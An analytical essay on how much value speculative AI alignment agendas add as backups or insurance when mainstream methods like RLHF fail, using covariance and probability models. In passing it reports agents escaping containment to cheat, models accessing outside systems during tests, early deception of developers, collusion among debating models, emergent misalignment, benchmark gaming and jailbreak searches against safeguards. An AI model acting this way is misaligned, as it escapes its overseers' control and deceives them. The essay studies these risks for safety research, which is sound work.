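# The insurance value of alignment research that pays off when other methods fail

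## Research meant for the case where other alignment methods fail

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when it behaves in unintended ways. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives recent examples, such as agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks. Researchers worry most about irreversible failures, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

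Leading developers put most of their alignment work into a few methods they already use. Some researchers instead work on approaches that would matter mainly if those methods failed. Each of these approaches will probably fail, but its supporters defend it as a backup or as a kind of insurance. These are different claims about the research's value, and the insurance claim needs an argument that the backup claim does not.

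### The methods in use

Mainstream methods are the alignment techniques that leading AI developers now use or plan to use. The basic one is training on feedback, and its best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer trains a language model to predict a vast amount of human text, then collects ratings of the model's answers and adjusts the model to give more highly rated answers.

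Training on feedback depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they can't do when the tasks are hard enough. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the model in that situation to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write whatever earns high marks, including answers the student knows are flawed. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep feedback accurate on such tasks. In one approach, AI assistants help the human judges, the developer trains a model on the improved judgments, and the better model then assists with the next round. In another, the developer trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hopes that it learns the task without copying the mistakes.

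Interpretability researchers try to decode a model's internal computations, partly to check whether it gives good answers for the right reasons. Developers also test models for bad behavior before release. They monitor and restrict models so that even a misaligned one would have trouble causing a catastrophe, a strategy Anthropic calls AI control. Control does nothing to make a model aligned, so if a developer's models have caused no disaster, the reason may be control or the models' weakness rather than alignment.

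### What makes an agenda speculative

A speculative agenda is a line of alignment research with a low chance of success that rests on premises mainstream methods do not share. The second half of the definition matters as much as the first. A long shot that relied on accurate human ratings would tend to fail in the same circumstances as RLHF, and would make a poor backup for it. (How far real agendas escape the mainstream's failures is disputed.)

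Scientist AI is a current example. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system that answers questions about the world without acting to change it. On their account agency rests on intelligence, goals and the means to act, and taking away any one of these would be enough to remove it. They limit two: the system has no lasting goals, and all it can do is compute the probabilities of answers. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

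LawZero holds that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring that it go one way or another, and this premise sets its agenda apart. Mainstream developers build systems that act and try to give them good aims, so they don't rely on this premise. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that most attempts at safety by design either do without neural networks or add assumptions far from the standard way of training leading models.

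By July 2026 Scientist AI had a formal safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor and an unusual way to train it:

- Developers would first relabel the training text, so that most sentences enter the data as "someone claimed this" and only things like direct measurements and proven statements enter as facts.
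- They would then train the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that ideal reasoning would assign given the data. They would never reward it for what its answers bring about once people use them.
- A guardrail would withhold any answer whose release raised the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if the system said nothing.

They prove that, if their assumptions hold, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Such patterns are rare among the predictors that training could start from, and training does not reward them.

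How much this proves depends on the assumptions. One is that dangerous predictors are rare, which is supported by plausibility arguments. The relabeling step is so far a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the nonprofit LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions and concedes that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. Bengio might well reject the phrase "low chance of success", but a conditional proof and a list of experiments are still far from a working system that can compete with the leading models. LawZero also hopes to use the predictor to check the actions of other companies' AI systems, which would make it useful even if mainstream methods mostly worked.

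Theoretical work on agency, often called agent foundations, is further from use. Its researchers ask what it takes for a physical system to have goals, and when one mind's concepts correspond to another's. They assume that nobody can reliably align a powerful system without a theory of what they are aligning. In 2025, for example, John Wentworth and David Lorell proved that, under certain conditions, two reasoners who make the same predictions can also translate between the hidden variables behind those predictions. A result like that might one day help developers find a human concept inside a neural network, but it is still far from a method for training a network.

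### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) had earlier given a general reason to work on agendas like these. The argument starts from the observation that engineers normally succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and then applies this to AI.

1. If trial and error works for alignment, developers can see the problems and fix them, or at least avoid making them worse, and humanity probably survives.
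2. So the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds in which trial and error fails for some reason.
3. Where trial and error works, further research changes the odds of survival very little, because people probably survive anyway.
4. Research meant to reduce the risk of extinction should therefore aim mostly at worlds where trial and error fails.

The premises locate the danger. They leave open whether research can do much about it there, which is one place where critics push back.

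Trial and error could fail because AI capabilities jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or because a model behaves well during testing in order to deceive its developers. Both reasons were already familiar in 2022, but Wentworth thinks neither is among the most robust ways for the process to break, and spends most of the essay on more mundane ones. Suppose a software executive pays programmers a bonus for every drop in the number of error messages. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks RLHF does the same thing to AI. Raters reward what looks good, so training removes the faults they notice and favors the faults they overlook. RLHF may well fix some problems at first, but the remaining ones are harder to see, and developers can't fix the ones they miss.

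Other failures come from not knowing what to look for. Someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator to run in a garage, get one that works perfectly, and never think to ask whether the design could also be used as a bomb. Similarly, leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to reveal the harm. Sometimes there is no good test. People can use trial and error to reduce the number of reported crimes, but that isn't the same as preventing crime. This matters for alignment because working out what people want is a central part of the problem.

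Wentworth's worlds, where trial and error fails, differ somewhat from worlds where mainstream methods fail. Interpretability, a mainstream method, tries to find problems that good behavior hides, and if it worked well enough, trial and error would work again. Conversely, developers in a hurry could fail to solve a problem that patient testing would have solved. The value of a speculative agenda as a backup depends on whether the mainstream methods fail in combination.

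### How far mainstream methods can be relied on in late 2026

Some of the best public evidence on that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic argues that the risk from misaligned models is low because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds.

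In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, as the three worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it made no redactions.

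METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and was based on much more access. It covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are weak, low risk is poor evidence that the alignment methods work. Anthropic gave the same reason for thinking earlier systems safe, and capabilities have grown a good deal since. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that most current models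 seemed pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if the hard part of alignment is still ahead.

Better measurement would help, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to game them. This closely resembles the hidden-problem failure that Wentworth described four years earlier.

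Trial and error has had some successes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Alignment training did not prevent this, but Anthropic found the cases and notified the affected parties. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Finding a problem and then looking for more like it is how trial and error should work, at least while the problems are still survivable.

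It would be hard to estimate from this evidence how likely mainstream methods are to hold up for much stronger systems. People who expect them to hold up can point to the incidents that developers caught, while people who doubt it can point to how little METR credited them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches. Speculative agendas are meant for the case where the problems are well beyond what those approaches can solve, in which he says "things look rather grim for everyone."

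### A backup and an insurance policy

A household example shows how to value something that helps when things go badly. A family heats its home with electricity. Each winter has a one-in-five chance of a long power cut, which would cost the family $2,000 in hotel bills and burst pipes. A winter with a cut and a winter without one are two *states of the world*, or ways things may turn out that the family can't control. For the same price, the family can buy either a wood stove, which would save $1,000 in a winter with a cut, or a more efficient electric heater, which would save $250 in a winter without one.

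| | No power cut (probability 0.8) | Power cut (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background outcome (no purchase) | $0 | −$2,000 | −$400 |
| Gain from the stove | $0 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Gain from the heater | $250 | $0 | $200 |

The *expected value* of each row is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The two purchases have the same expected value, but the stove is a *hedge* because it helps in the winter when the family is already badly off, while the heater helps when things are fine anyway.

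*Covariance* measures this difference as the expected value of the product of two quantities, minus the product of their expected values. For the stove and the background outcome, the first term is 0.2 × (−2,000) × 1,000 = −400,000 and the second is (−400) × 200 = −80,000, so the covariance is −320,000. For the heater, the first term is zero, so the covariance is 0 − (−80,000) = +80,000. The units, squared dollars, mean little, but the signs matter. A negative covariance means that the gain tends to come when the background outcome is poor.

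In alignment, the background outcome is how well things would go without the research, which depends mostly on whether mainstream methods work. A speculative agenda meant for the case where they fail is like the stove, while research that makes a mainstream method cheaper or more pleasant to use, when it would have worked anyway, is like the heater.

The claim that a speculative agenda is a useful backup corresponds to the $200. The agenda's backup value is the probability that mainstream methods fail and the agenda succeeds. Everyone has reason to count this value, including people who are indifferent to risk. Wentworth makes only this kind of argument, about where research can raise the chance of survival, and never mentions risk aversion.

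Saying that the agenda deserves a premium as insurance is like saying that the family should prefer the stove to the heater although their expected values are equal. That may be right, since a family that would struggle to find $2,000 has good reason to value a dollar more during the power cut than in an ordinary winter. But this preference gives the bad state extra weight, and a funder who shares it has to defend that weight. The fact that the research would help when other methods fail isn't a sufficient defense, because the expected value already includes it, just as the stove's $200 already accounts for the chance of a power cut.

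## When a second method raises the chance of success

Correlation matters even to someone who cares only about expected value. They still need to know how often a speculative agenda would succeed where mainstream methods fail, which depends partly on whether the agenda and those methods tend to succeed in the same circumstances.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, returns to a 1961 example by the economist Richard Nelson. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million. The design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million, and a 60 percent chance of being poor, in which case finishing it costs another $100 million. With one prototype, the expected total cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With prototypes of two different designs, the chance that at least one is good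 rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, a saving that does not depend on the air force being averse to risk. The expected time to completion also falls, from 58 months to about 51.

The saving depends on the designs succeeding or failing independently. If, for example, both used the same engine and the engine alone determined whether they succeeded, the second prototype would never help. The air force would spend an extra $10 million on it, and the expected cost would be $100 million.

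The economists Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) study the general version of this problem in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. They argue that research differs from financial investment because often only one project in the portfolio ends up being useful. If two teams solve the same problem, the second solution adds little. In their main model, society is indifferent to risk and benefits from only the better of two projects' results. Society therefore gains when the projects are less correlated, as long as this doesn't make either one worse or more expensive.

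They also show that, under their assumptions, competing firms choose projects that are too similar. If a firm moves to a more unusual approach, its rival is more likely to succeed when the firm fails. Society gains from this, but the firm earns nothing. AI developers may neglect backups for a similar reason, although the model describes a race for a prize, and much alignment research isn't a race of that kind.

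### When either method is enough

Let *m* be the probability that mainstream methods succeed and *s* the probability that the speculative agenda does. Suppose that either success would be enough to avoid a catastrophe, so the two are substitutes. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the expected value of their product is just the chance that both succeed, and the covariance between them is

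Cov = P(both succeed) − ms.

The agenda changes the outcome only if it succeeds and mainstream methods fail. To find the chance of that, take the agenda's whole chance of success and subtract the part where mainstream methods succeed too:

backup value = s − P(both succeed) = s − (ms + Cov) = s(1 − m) − Cov.

Engineers use the same identity for backup software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) considers two programs that monitor a plant, either of which can shut it down. The chance that both fail in an emergency is the product of their separate chances of failure plus a covariance.

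Take m = 0.7 and s = 0.05 as an illustration (nobody has good estimates of either number). The backup value could then be anything from zero to the agenda's entire chance of success:

| When the agenda works | Chance both succeed | Covariance | Correlation coefficient | Agenda's chance if mainstream methods fail | Backup value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where mainstream methods work | 0.05 | +0.015 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
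| Independently of them | 0.035 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Only where they fail | 0 | −0.035 | −0.35 | 0.167 | 0.05 |

So the overall chance of success is 0.70, 0.715 or 0.75, depending on the correlation. In general, the chance that both succeed is at most the smaller of m and s, and at least the larger of zero and m + s − 1. The backup value is therefore at least zero, or at least s − m if the agenda is the more likely of the two to succeed. It is at most the smaller of s and 1 − m.

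Estimating the correlation correctly matters more when there are many methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an example with ten safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, where it is enough for any one to work. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10 percent.

Researchers often share premises and methods, so their results can be wrong for the same reason. Checking pairs of methods for correlation isn't enough to establish independence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that groups of research papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose two mainstream methods each have a 50 percent chance of working, independently, and a speculative agenda works only if exactly one of them does. Knowing whether one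 mainstream method worked wouldn't help anyone predict whether the agenda will, so the agenda has zero correlation with each of them. Yet whenever both mainstream methods fail, the agenda fails too, so it has no value as a backup.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked on one possible substitute in alignment, a way of training agents that don't resist being shut down. Dung and Mai suggest keeping it in reserve. Nobody yet knows whether current training methods will produce systems that seriously resist shutdown. If they do, developers would benefit from having another method to switch to.

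Vaccine development is a more familiar case. Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, planned to back two candidates for each of four technologies. Perna (2021) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that this was meant to reduce the risk of failure in safety, efficacy, manufacturing or scheduling. By the end of January 2021, five of the program's six candidates at the time had reached the last phase of clinical trials, according to the US government's audit office (GAO, 2021). One good vaccine would have provided much of the benefit, though additional ones still increased supply.

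Waiting for the main method to fail before starting on the backup is sometimes cheaper. Scherer calculates that the air force in Nelson's example would spend only $80.4 million on average if it built up to three prototypes one at a time and stopped at the first good one, but it would wait nearly 66 months for its aircraft. In alignment, waiting also requires that someone notice the failure while there is still time to develop an alternative. Most of the failures that worry Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* are ones people would not notice in time.

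### A better number than the correlation

A correlation coefficient is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and +1, here by dividing by the square root of m(1 − m)s(1 − s), which is about 0.1. In the most favorable row of the table, the agenda never succeeds when mainstream methods do. That is the most negative relationship possible here, yet the coefficient is only about −0.35, which many people would read as fairly weak. A coefficient of +0.15, smaller still in magnitude, eliminates the backup value completely.

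The coefficient stays small because the agenda usually fails. Mainstream methods fail 30 percent of the time, so an agenda that succeeds 5 percent of the time can't succeed in most of those cases. For the coefficient to be −1, the agenda would have to succeed exactly when mainstream methods fail, and so succeed 30 percent of the time.

Correlations that strong are more plausible between rival theories. Dasgupta and Maskin remark that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows in advance which it is. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, discusses how a scientific community should divide its effort in such situations. In one of his examples, an experiment by Lavoisier in 1787 shifts the evidence slightly, from favoring the phlogiston theory of combustion to favoring Lavoisier's own, which now has a 51 percent degree of confirmation. *Research motivations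 and the division of cognitive labor* describes Kitcher's view that each chemist would be rational to change sides, although the community would do better to keep some people on the less likely theory. But that theory still has a 49 percent chance of being right. A typical speculative agenda starts with a much lower chance, and the other approaches may all be wrong too.

For most purposes it is better to ask for the conditional probability that the agenda succeeds if mainstream methods fail. If this is *q*, then

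backup value = (1 − m)q.

In the table, q is 0, 5 percent or about 17 percent. Unlike a correlation, q is something a researcher can try to picture, by imagining that training on feedback, scalable oversight and interpretability have together failed to align the strongest models and asking how likely this agenda would be to work then. Wentworth's advice to aim at worlds where trial and error fails is roughly advice to choose research by q instead of s.

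Separating the two numbers also helps funders see where they disagree. If two funders agree that q is 5 percent, but one puts m at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, their backup values are 0.015 and 0.035, and they should argue about mainstream methods. But a funder who lowers m should also reconsider q, because whatever makes mainstream methods fail may also make the agenda less likely to work.

Comparing the two numbers can also reveal an inconsistency. Since s includes (1 − m)q, it can't be smaller than (1 − m)q. Someone who thinks m is 0.7 and gives an agenda a 50 percent chance of working if mainstream methods fail must therefore give it at least a 15 percent chance of working overall. Supporters who call their agenda a long shot but also expect it to work if mainstream methods fail are probably contradicting themselves, unless they think mainstream methods are very unlikely to fail.

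A method with a low chance of success can still be a good backup. Suppose another method has a 50 percent chance of working overall but, because it resembles the existing ones, only a 3 percent chance if they fail. It adds 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 to the chance of success, less than the 0.015 added by an independent agenda with a 5 percent chance of working. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that research should often favor techniques with unusual failure conditions over more dependable ones that fail when the others do.

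A different method is often, but not always, the better choice. If the familiar method had a 10 percent chance of working when the others fail, it would add 0.03 to the overall chance of success and be the better choice. Littlewood and colleagues warn software managers against assuming that a different method is always better. A program written by a very different method may fail on different inputs from the original, yet be so unreliable that two programs written by the original method would have made a safer pair. They add that the best pair may also consist of two methods that are each worse than the ones the manager would have picked individually.

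### When both methods are needed

Sometimes a speculative agenda supplies something mainstream methods lack but can't replace them, so the two are complements. Agent foundations might work like this. Suppose developers learned from a theory of concepts how to recognize, inside a neural network, what people mean by "harm". Even if the theory were correct, it would be useless without working interpretability tools to find that concept and a training method to make the model avoid harm.

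Let m now be the chance that mainstream methods do their part. Without the agenda the outcome is bad in any case, so the agenda contributes the whole chance that both succeed:

contribution = ms + Cov.

Positive correlation now adds value. With m = 0.7 and s = 0.05, the contribution is 0.035 if the agenda and mainstream methods succeed independently, 0.05 if the agenda works only where mainstream methods do, and zero if it works only where they fail. The backup value and this contribution always add up to s, because every success of the agenda happens either alongside a mainstream success or without one. For a given s, correlation changes only how it is divided between the two.

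This makes it risky to praise an agenda for being unlike everything else. If the agenda needs interpretability to work, a funder should hope that the two succeed in the same scenarios.

Dung and Mai describe two mainstream methods that could be substitutes or complements, depending on what goes wrong. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, but it fails if the debaters collude against the judge. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but it might fail on a model that learned to deceive early in training. One method may be enough if future models have only one of these problems, but developers will need both methods if models have both. Dung and Mai think the two methods could together prevent almost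 all the kinds of failure they list, if the methods turn out to be compatible. Whether debate works in practice is still an open question.

### Agendas that do some of each

Many agendas would help in more than one way. Bengio's Scientist AI could be a substitute if people used it instead of AI agents to answer questions and speed up research. It could also be a guardrail that checks the actions of someone else's agent, in which case it would work together with whatever training that agent had received. Anyone valuing it has to estimate each use separately, because the same correlation with mainstream methods could make one use less valuable and the other more valuable.

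Theory can also improve mainstream methods without becoming a method itself. For debate, theorists have proved that, under idealized assumptions, honest strategies can win even against much stronger opponents. Developers can use such a result to decide which version of debate to build. Suppose a speculative agenda has a 5 percent chance of working as an independent backup, and a 20 percent chance of failing as a backup but producing theory that raises the mainstream chance of success from 0.70 to 0.75. The backup adds 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 to the overall chance of success, and the theory adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. A funder who counted only the backup would therefore miss two-fifths of the agenda's value.

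It can be hard to know in advance which role a method will play. Scherer recounts that American officials working on the atomic bomb initially supported five ways of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Which methods seemed most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation, one of the favorites in December 1941, proved intractable, and officials canceled its plant within a year. Another favorite, gaseous diffusion, helped produce the material for the Hiroshima bomb, but it had to be combined with electromagnetic separation, which officials had funded as an alternative.

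### What a negative correlation can't do

An agenda's backup value can't exceed s, its own chance of success. If that chance is one in 10,000, the agenda adds at most one in 10,000 to the overall chance of success, even if it works only where mainstream methods fail. Mainstream researchers would achieve as much by raising their own chance from 0.7 to 0.7001. Compared with independence, the best possible correlation multiplies the backup value by at most 1/(1 − m), or about 3.3 when m, the mainstream chance of success, is 0.7. That increase matters for an agenda with a 5 percent chance but makes very little difference for one with a negligible chance, so we still need some reason to think an agenda might work, however different it is from mainstream methods.

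Even that improvement is difficult to establish. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that programs written by different methods could in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and colleagues, reviewing the field twelve years later, saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application. Engineers can at least run two finished programs on the same inputs and count the failures they share. Nobody can do that with an alignment agenda that doesn't yet have a working system. A funder who knew that the correlation was negative could treat s(1 − m) as a cautious estimate of the backup value, but without that knowledge the figure may well be too high.

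### Why this is not yet insurance value

When either method is enough, the agenda's gain arrives only where mainstream methods have failed. It is a hedge in the same sense as the wood stove, and it would be one even if the methods' chances of success were independent. The covariance between the gain and mainstream success is −m times the backup value, or −0.0105 in the independent case, which is negative whenever the agenda has any backup value at all. (When both methods are needed, the outcome without the agenda is bad in every state, so the gain can't covary with it.)

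As with the stove, though, the expected value already includes this. The 0.015 is an ordinary increase in the chance of a good outcome, with each state weighted by its probability.

Research that improves already good outcomes is the counterpart of the efficient heater. Suppose a catastrophe scores 0, a good outcome scores 1, and another project would make the good outcome 2.14 percent better whenever mainstream methods succeed. With a 0.7 probability of that success, the project's expected value is 0.7 × 0.0214 = 0.015, the same as the agenda's. Only a funder who gives extra weight to the cases where mainstream methods fail would pay more for the agenda.

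## Whether speculative and mainstream methods fail together

A speculative agenda's chance of working after mainstream methods fail depends on why they failed. If raters could no longer judge a strong model's answers, that failure wouldn't affect an agenda that never uses raters. But if developers had one year to align a system that needed ten, the agenda probably ran out of time too. Nobody can directly measure the correlation between speculative and mainstream failures, but there are reasons to expect it to be negative for some agendas and positive for others, and some evidence from software and existing AI safeguards.

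### Agendas that bet against a mainstream premise

A negative correlation is most plausible when an agenda is useful mainly if some mainstream premise is false. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before co-founding the research organization Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that the leading developers' plans all combine training for good character, scalable oversight and close monitoring. He thinks this mixture could work. But it relies on good behavior carrying over from systems that people can supervise to systems that they can't, and the developers have no data from the second kind.

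Irving distrusts such generalization partly because of his experience at DeepMind. His team there trained a model called Sparrow mainly to answer factual questions, and it became fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When they later trained it on poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that stronger models may generalize better, but he thinks developers rely too heavily on generalization.

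Resolution's researchers plan, among other things, to write mathematical models of a superhuman system and work out which forms of oversight would succeed on it. Developers are betting that good behavior will carry over to such systems anyway. If it does, they can do without this work, so most of its value lies in worlds where it doesn't. The work is still not a complete backup, because Resolution mostly hopes to improve methods developers already use, and the improved methods would need the rest of the developers' training and monitoring to work.

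Other agendas have premises that differ from the mainstream's but don't oppose them. Scientist AI's premise, that understanding doesn't require wanting anything, has little to do with whether raters can judge a model's answers. On these premises alone, the two approaches would fail roughly independently. But they could still fail for a common reason. If goals tend to emerge in any sufficiently capable system, Scientist AI won't stay free of them, and models trained on feedback are more likely to acquire goals that nobody intended.

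### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques by the conditions in which each might fail. They knew of no earlier study devoted to this question. Five of the techniques are RLHF, debate, representation engineering, Scientist AI and weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. The other two are RLAIF, in which an AI that follows written principles replaces or assists the human raters, and iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weak AIs and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined result.

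"Yes" in the table means that Dung and Mai see a non-negligible chance of the technique failing in that condition.

| Technique | Developers won't pay for safety | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is as hard as doing | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
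| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first column concerns what Dung and Mai call the safety tax, usually the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. RLHF has almost no safety tax, since it also makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers. RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering fit easily into current training. Scientist AI will probably produce less capable systems than standard training for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Debate requires many rounds and a human judge, but AI judges or small amounts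 of debate training might make it practical.

Capability gains threaten methods that need a competent supervisor, such as RLHF, which relies on human raters. In RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, one AI can supervise a more capable one, but a large enough jump in capability would leave the supervisor too weak. Dung and Mai doubt that people could judge a debate between superintelligent systems any better than gorillas could judge a debate between people. They think representation engineering might escape the problem because it acts directly on the internal mechanisms behind a behavior. With iterated amplification, the person who divides up the tasks controls which skills the AI learns. Dung and Mai are unsure about Scientist AI, since agency may emerge in very capable systems anyway, and even a system without goals could manipulate people or help someone misuse it.

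If a model begins to deceive its developers early enough, it can behave well throughout RLHF, RLAIF or weak-to-strong training and keep its own aims. It may also evade representation engineering, which developers apply only after the model has its capabilities. A successful debate could expose the deception, while Scientist AI is meant to lack the agency that deception requires. Collusion is a danger wherever one AI teaches or judges another. RLHF avoids it because its feedback comes only from humans. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail for another system might collude with that system, but perhaps not if the Scientist AI really had no goals.

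In recent experiments, language models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. This happened to models that had been through RLHF, and Dung and Mai see no reason to think that RLAIF, weak-to-strong training or debate would prevent it. Representation engineering might prevent it, because other researchers have linked the effect to internal representations of "evil" personas. Scientist AI and iterated amplification would not use the kind of pretraining in which models acquire those personas.

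RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate all depend on answers being substantially easier to judge than to produce. Every technique except Scientist AI could also fail if a model learned the wrong lesson from its alignment training, such as to be honest only in situations that resemble training.

Dung and Mai conclude that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses, while Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these but cost much more. Debate and representation engineering fall in between, and each largely avoids the other's weaknesses. Dung and Mai find Scientist AI the more practical of the two expensive techniques because it needs no human annotation and has no obvious ceiling on performance. They suggest public funding because private companies are unlikely to accept the cost.

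The table also suggests that Scientist AI could be a very good backup, provided that somebody builds it and developers agree to use it. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering share two weaknesses, early deception and dangerous generalization, and Scientist AI has neither. This comparison leaves out debate because, according to Dung and Mai, nobody had shown it working in a leading general-purpose model.

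Dung and Mai's analysis has some inconsistencies. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists "no" for both. They also write that extreme capability gains are a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table lists "unclear". In one place they describe representation engineering as vulnerable only to deception, and in another they call dangerous generalization a key weakness of it. If the text is right and the table is wrong, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and looks much less distinctive, though Scientist AI is still distinctive.

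More importantly, the table has no probabilities. A technique with one very likely weakness could be a worse bet than a technique with five remote ones. Techniques with different weaknesses might also fail at the same time, because the conditions that defeat them may occur together. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities could make both deception and collusion more likely. Three of the seven techniques are closely related, so some overlap is unsurprising. Agent foundations isn't one of the seven. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which might catch problems that training missed. They describe the analysis as exploratory and expect evidence to change it.

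### Difficulty that every method shares

A theoretical comparison of this kind can miss the possibility that alignment is hard for every method. Engineers have met the same problem with backup software. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee modeled it in 1985. They showed that programs may not fail independently, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated, because some inputs are hard for every team.

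*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the result in a general form. If a common difficulty makes both programs more likely to fail, the covariance between their failures can't be negative. It is zero only in special cases, such as when every input is equally hard for one of the programs. (The covariance between two methods' failures is the same as the covariance between their successes.)

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested many versions of a program, written by AI agents, on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

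The closest evidence from AI safety is about safeguards against misuse. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards, including filters, a separate guard model and probes that read a model's internal activity. They ran an automated search for ways to get harmful requests past each safeguard, then compared which requests got through.

As a baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search twice against a model with no safeguards, and the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. The experiment could not distinguish any of the 21 pairs of safeguards from that baseline. Excluding pairs that involved the guard model, 71 percent of the association disappeared once they accounted for how easily each request got past the unprotected model. Much of the correlation therefore came from some requests being easier than others, whatever the safeguard. Where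 they could make a meaningful comparison, the full set of safeguards also let through more than the separate measurements had suggested.

This is only a distant analogy for alignment research. The target models were small and old, and every safeguard protected the same underlying model, whereas a working Scientist AI might replace that model altogether. But the result shows that mechanisms that look different may not fail independently.

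### Easy, medium and hard worlds

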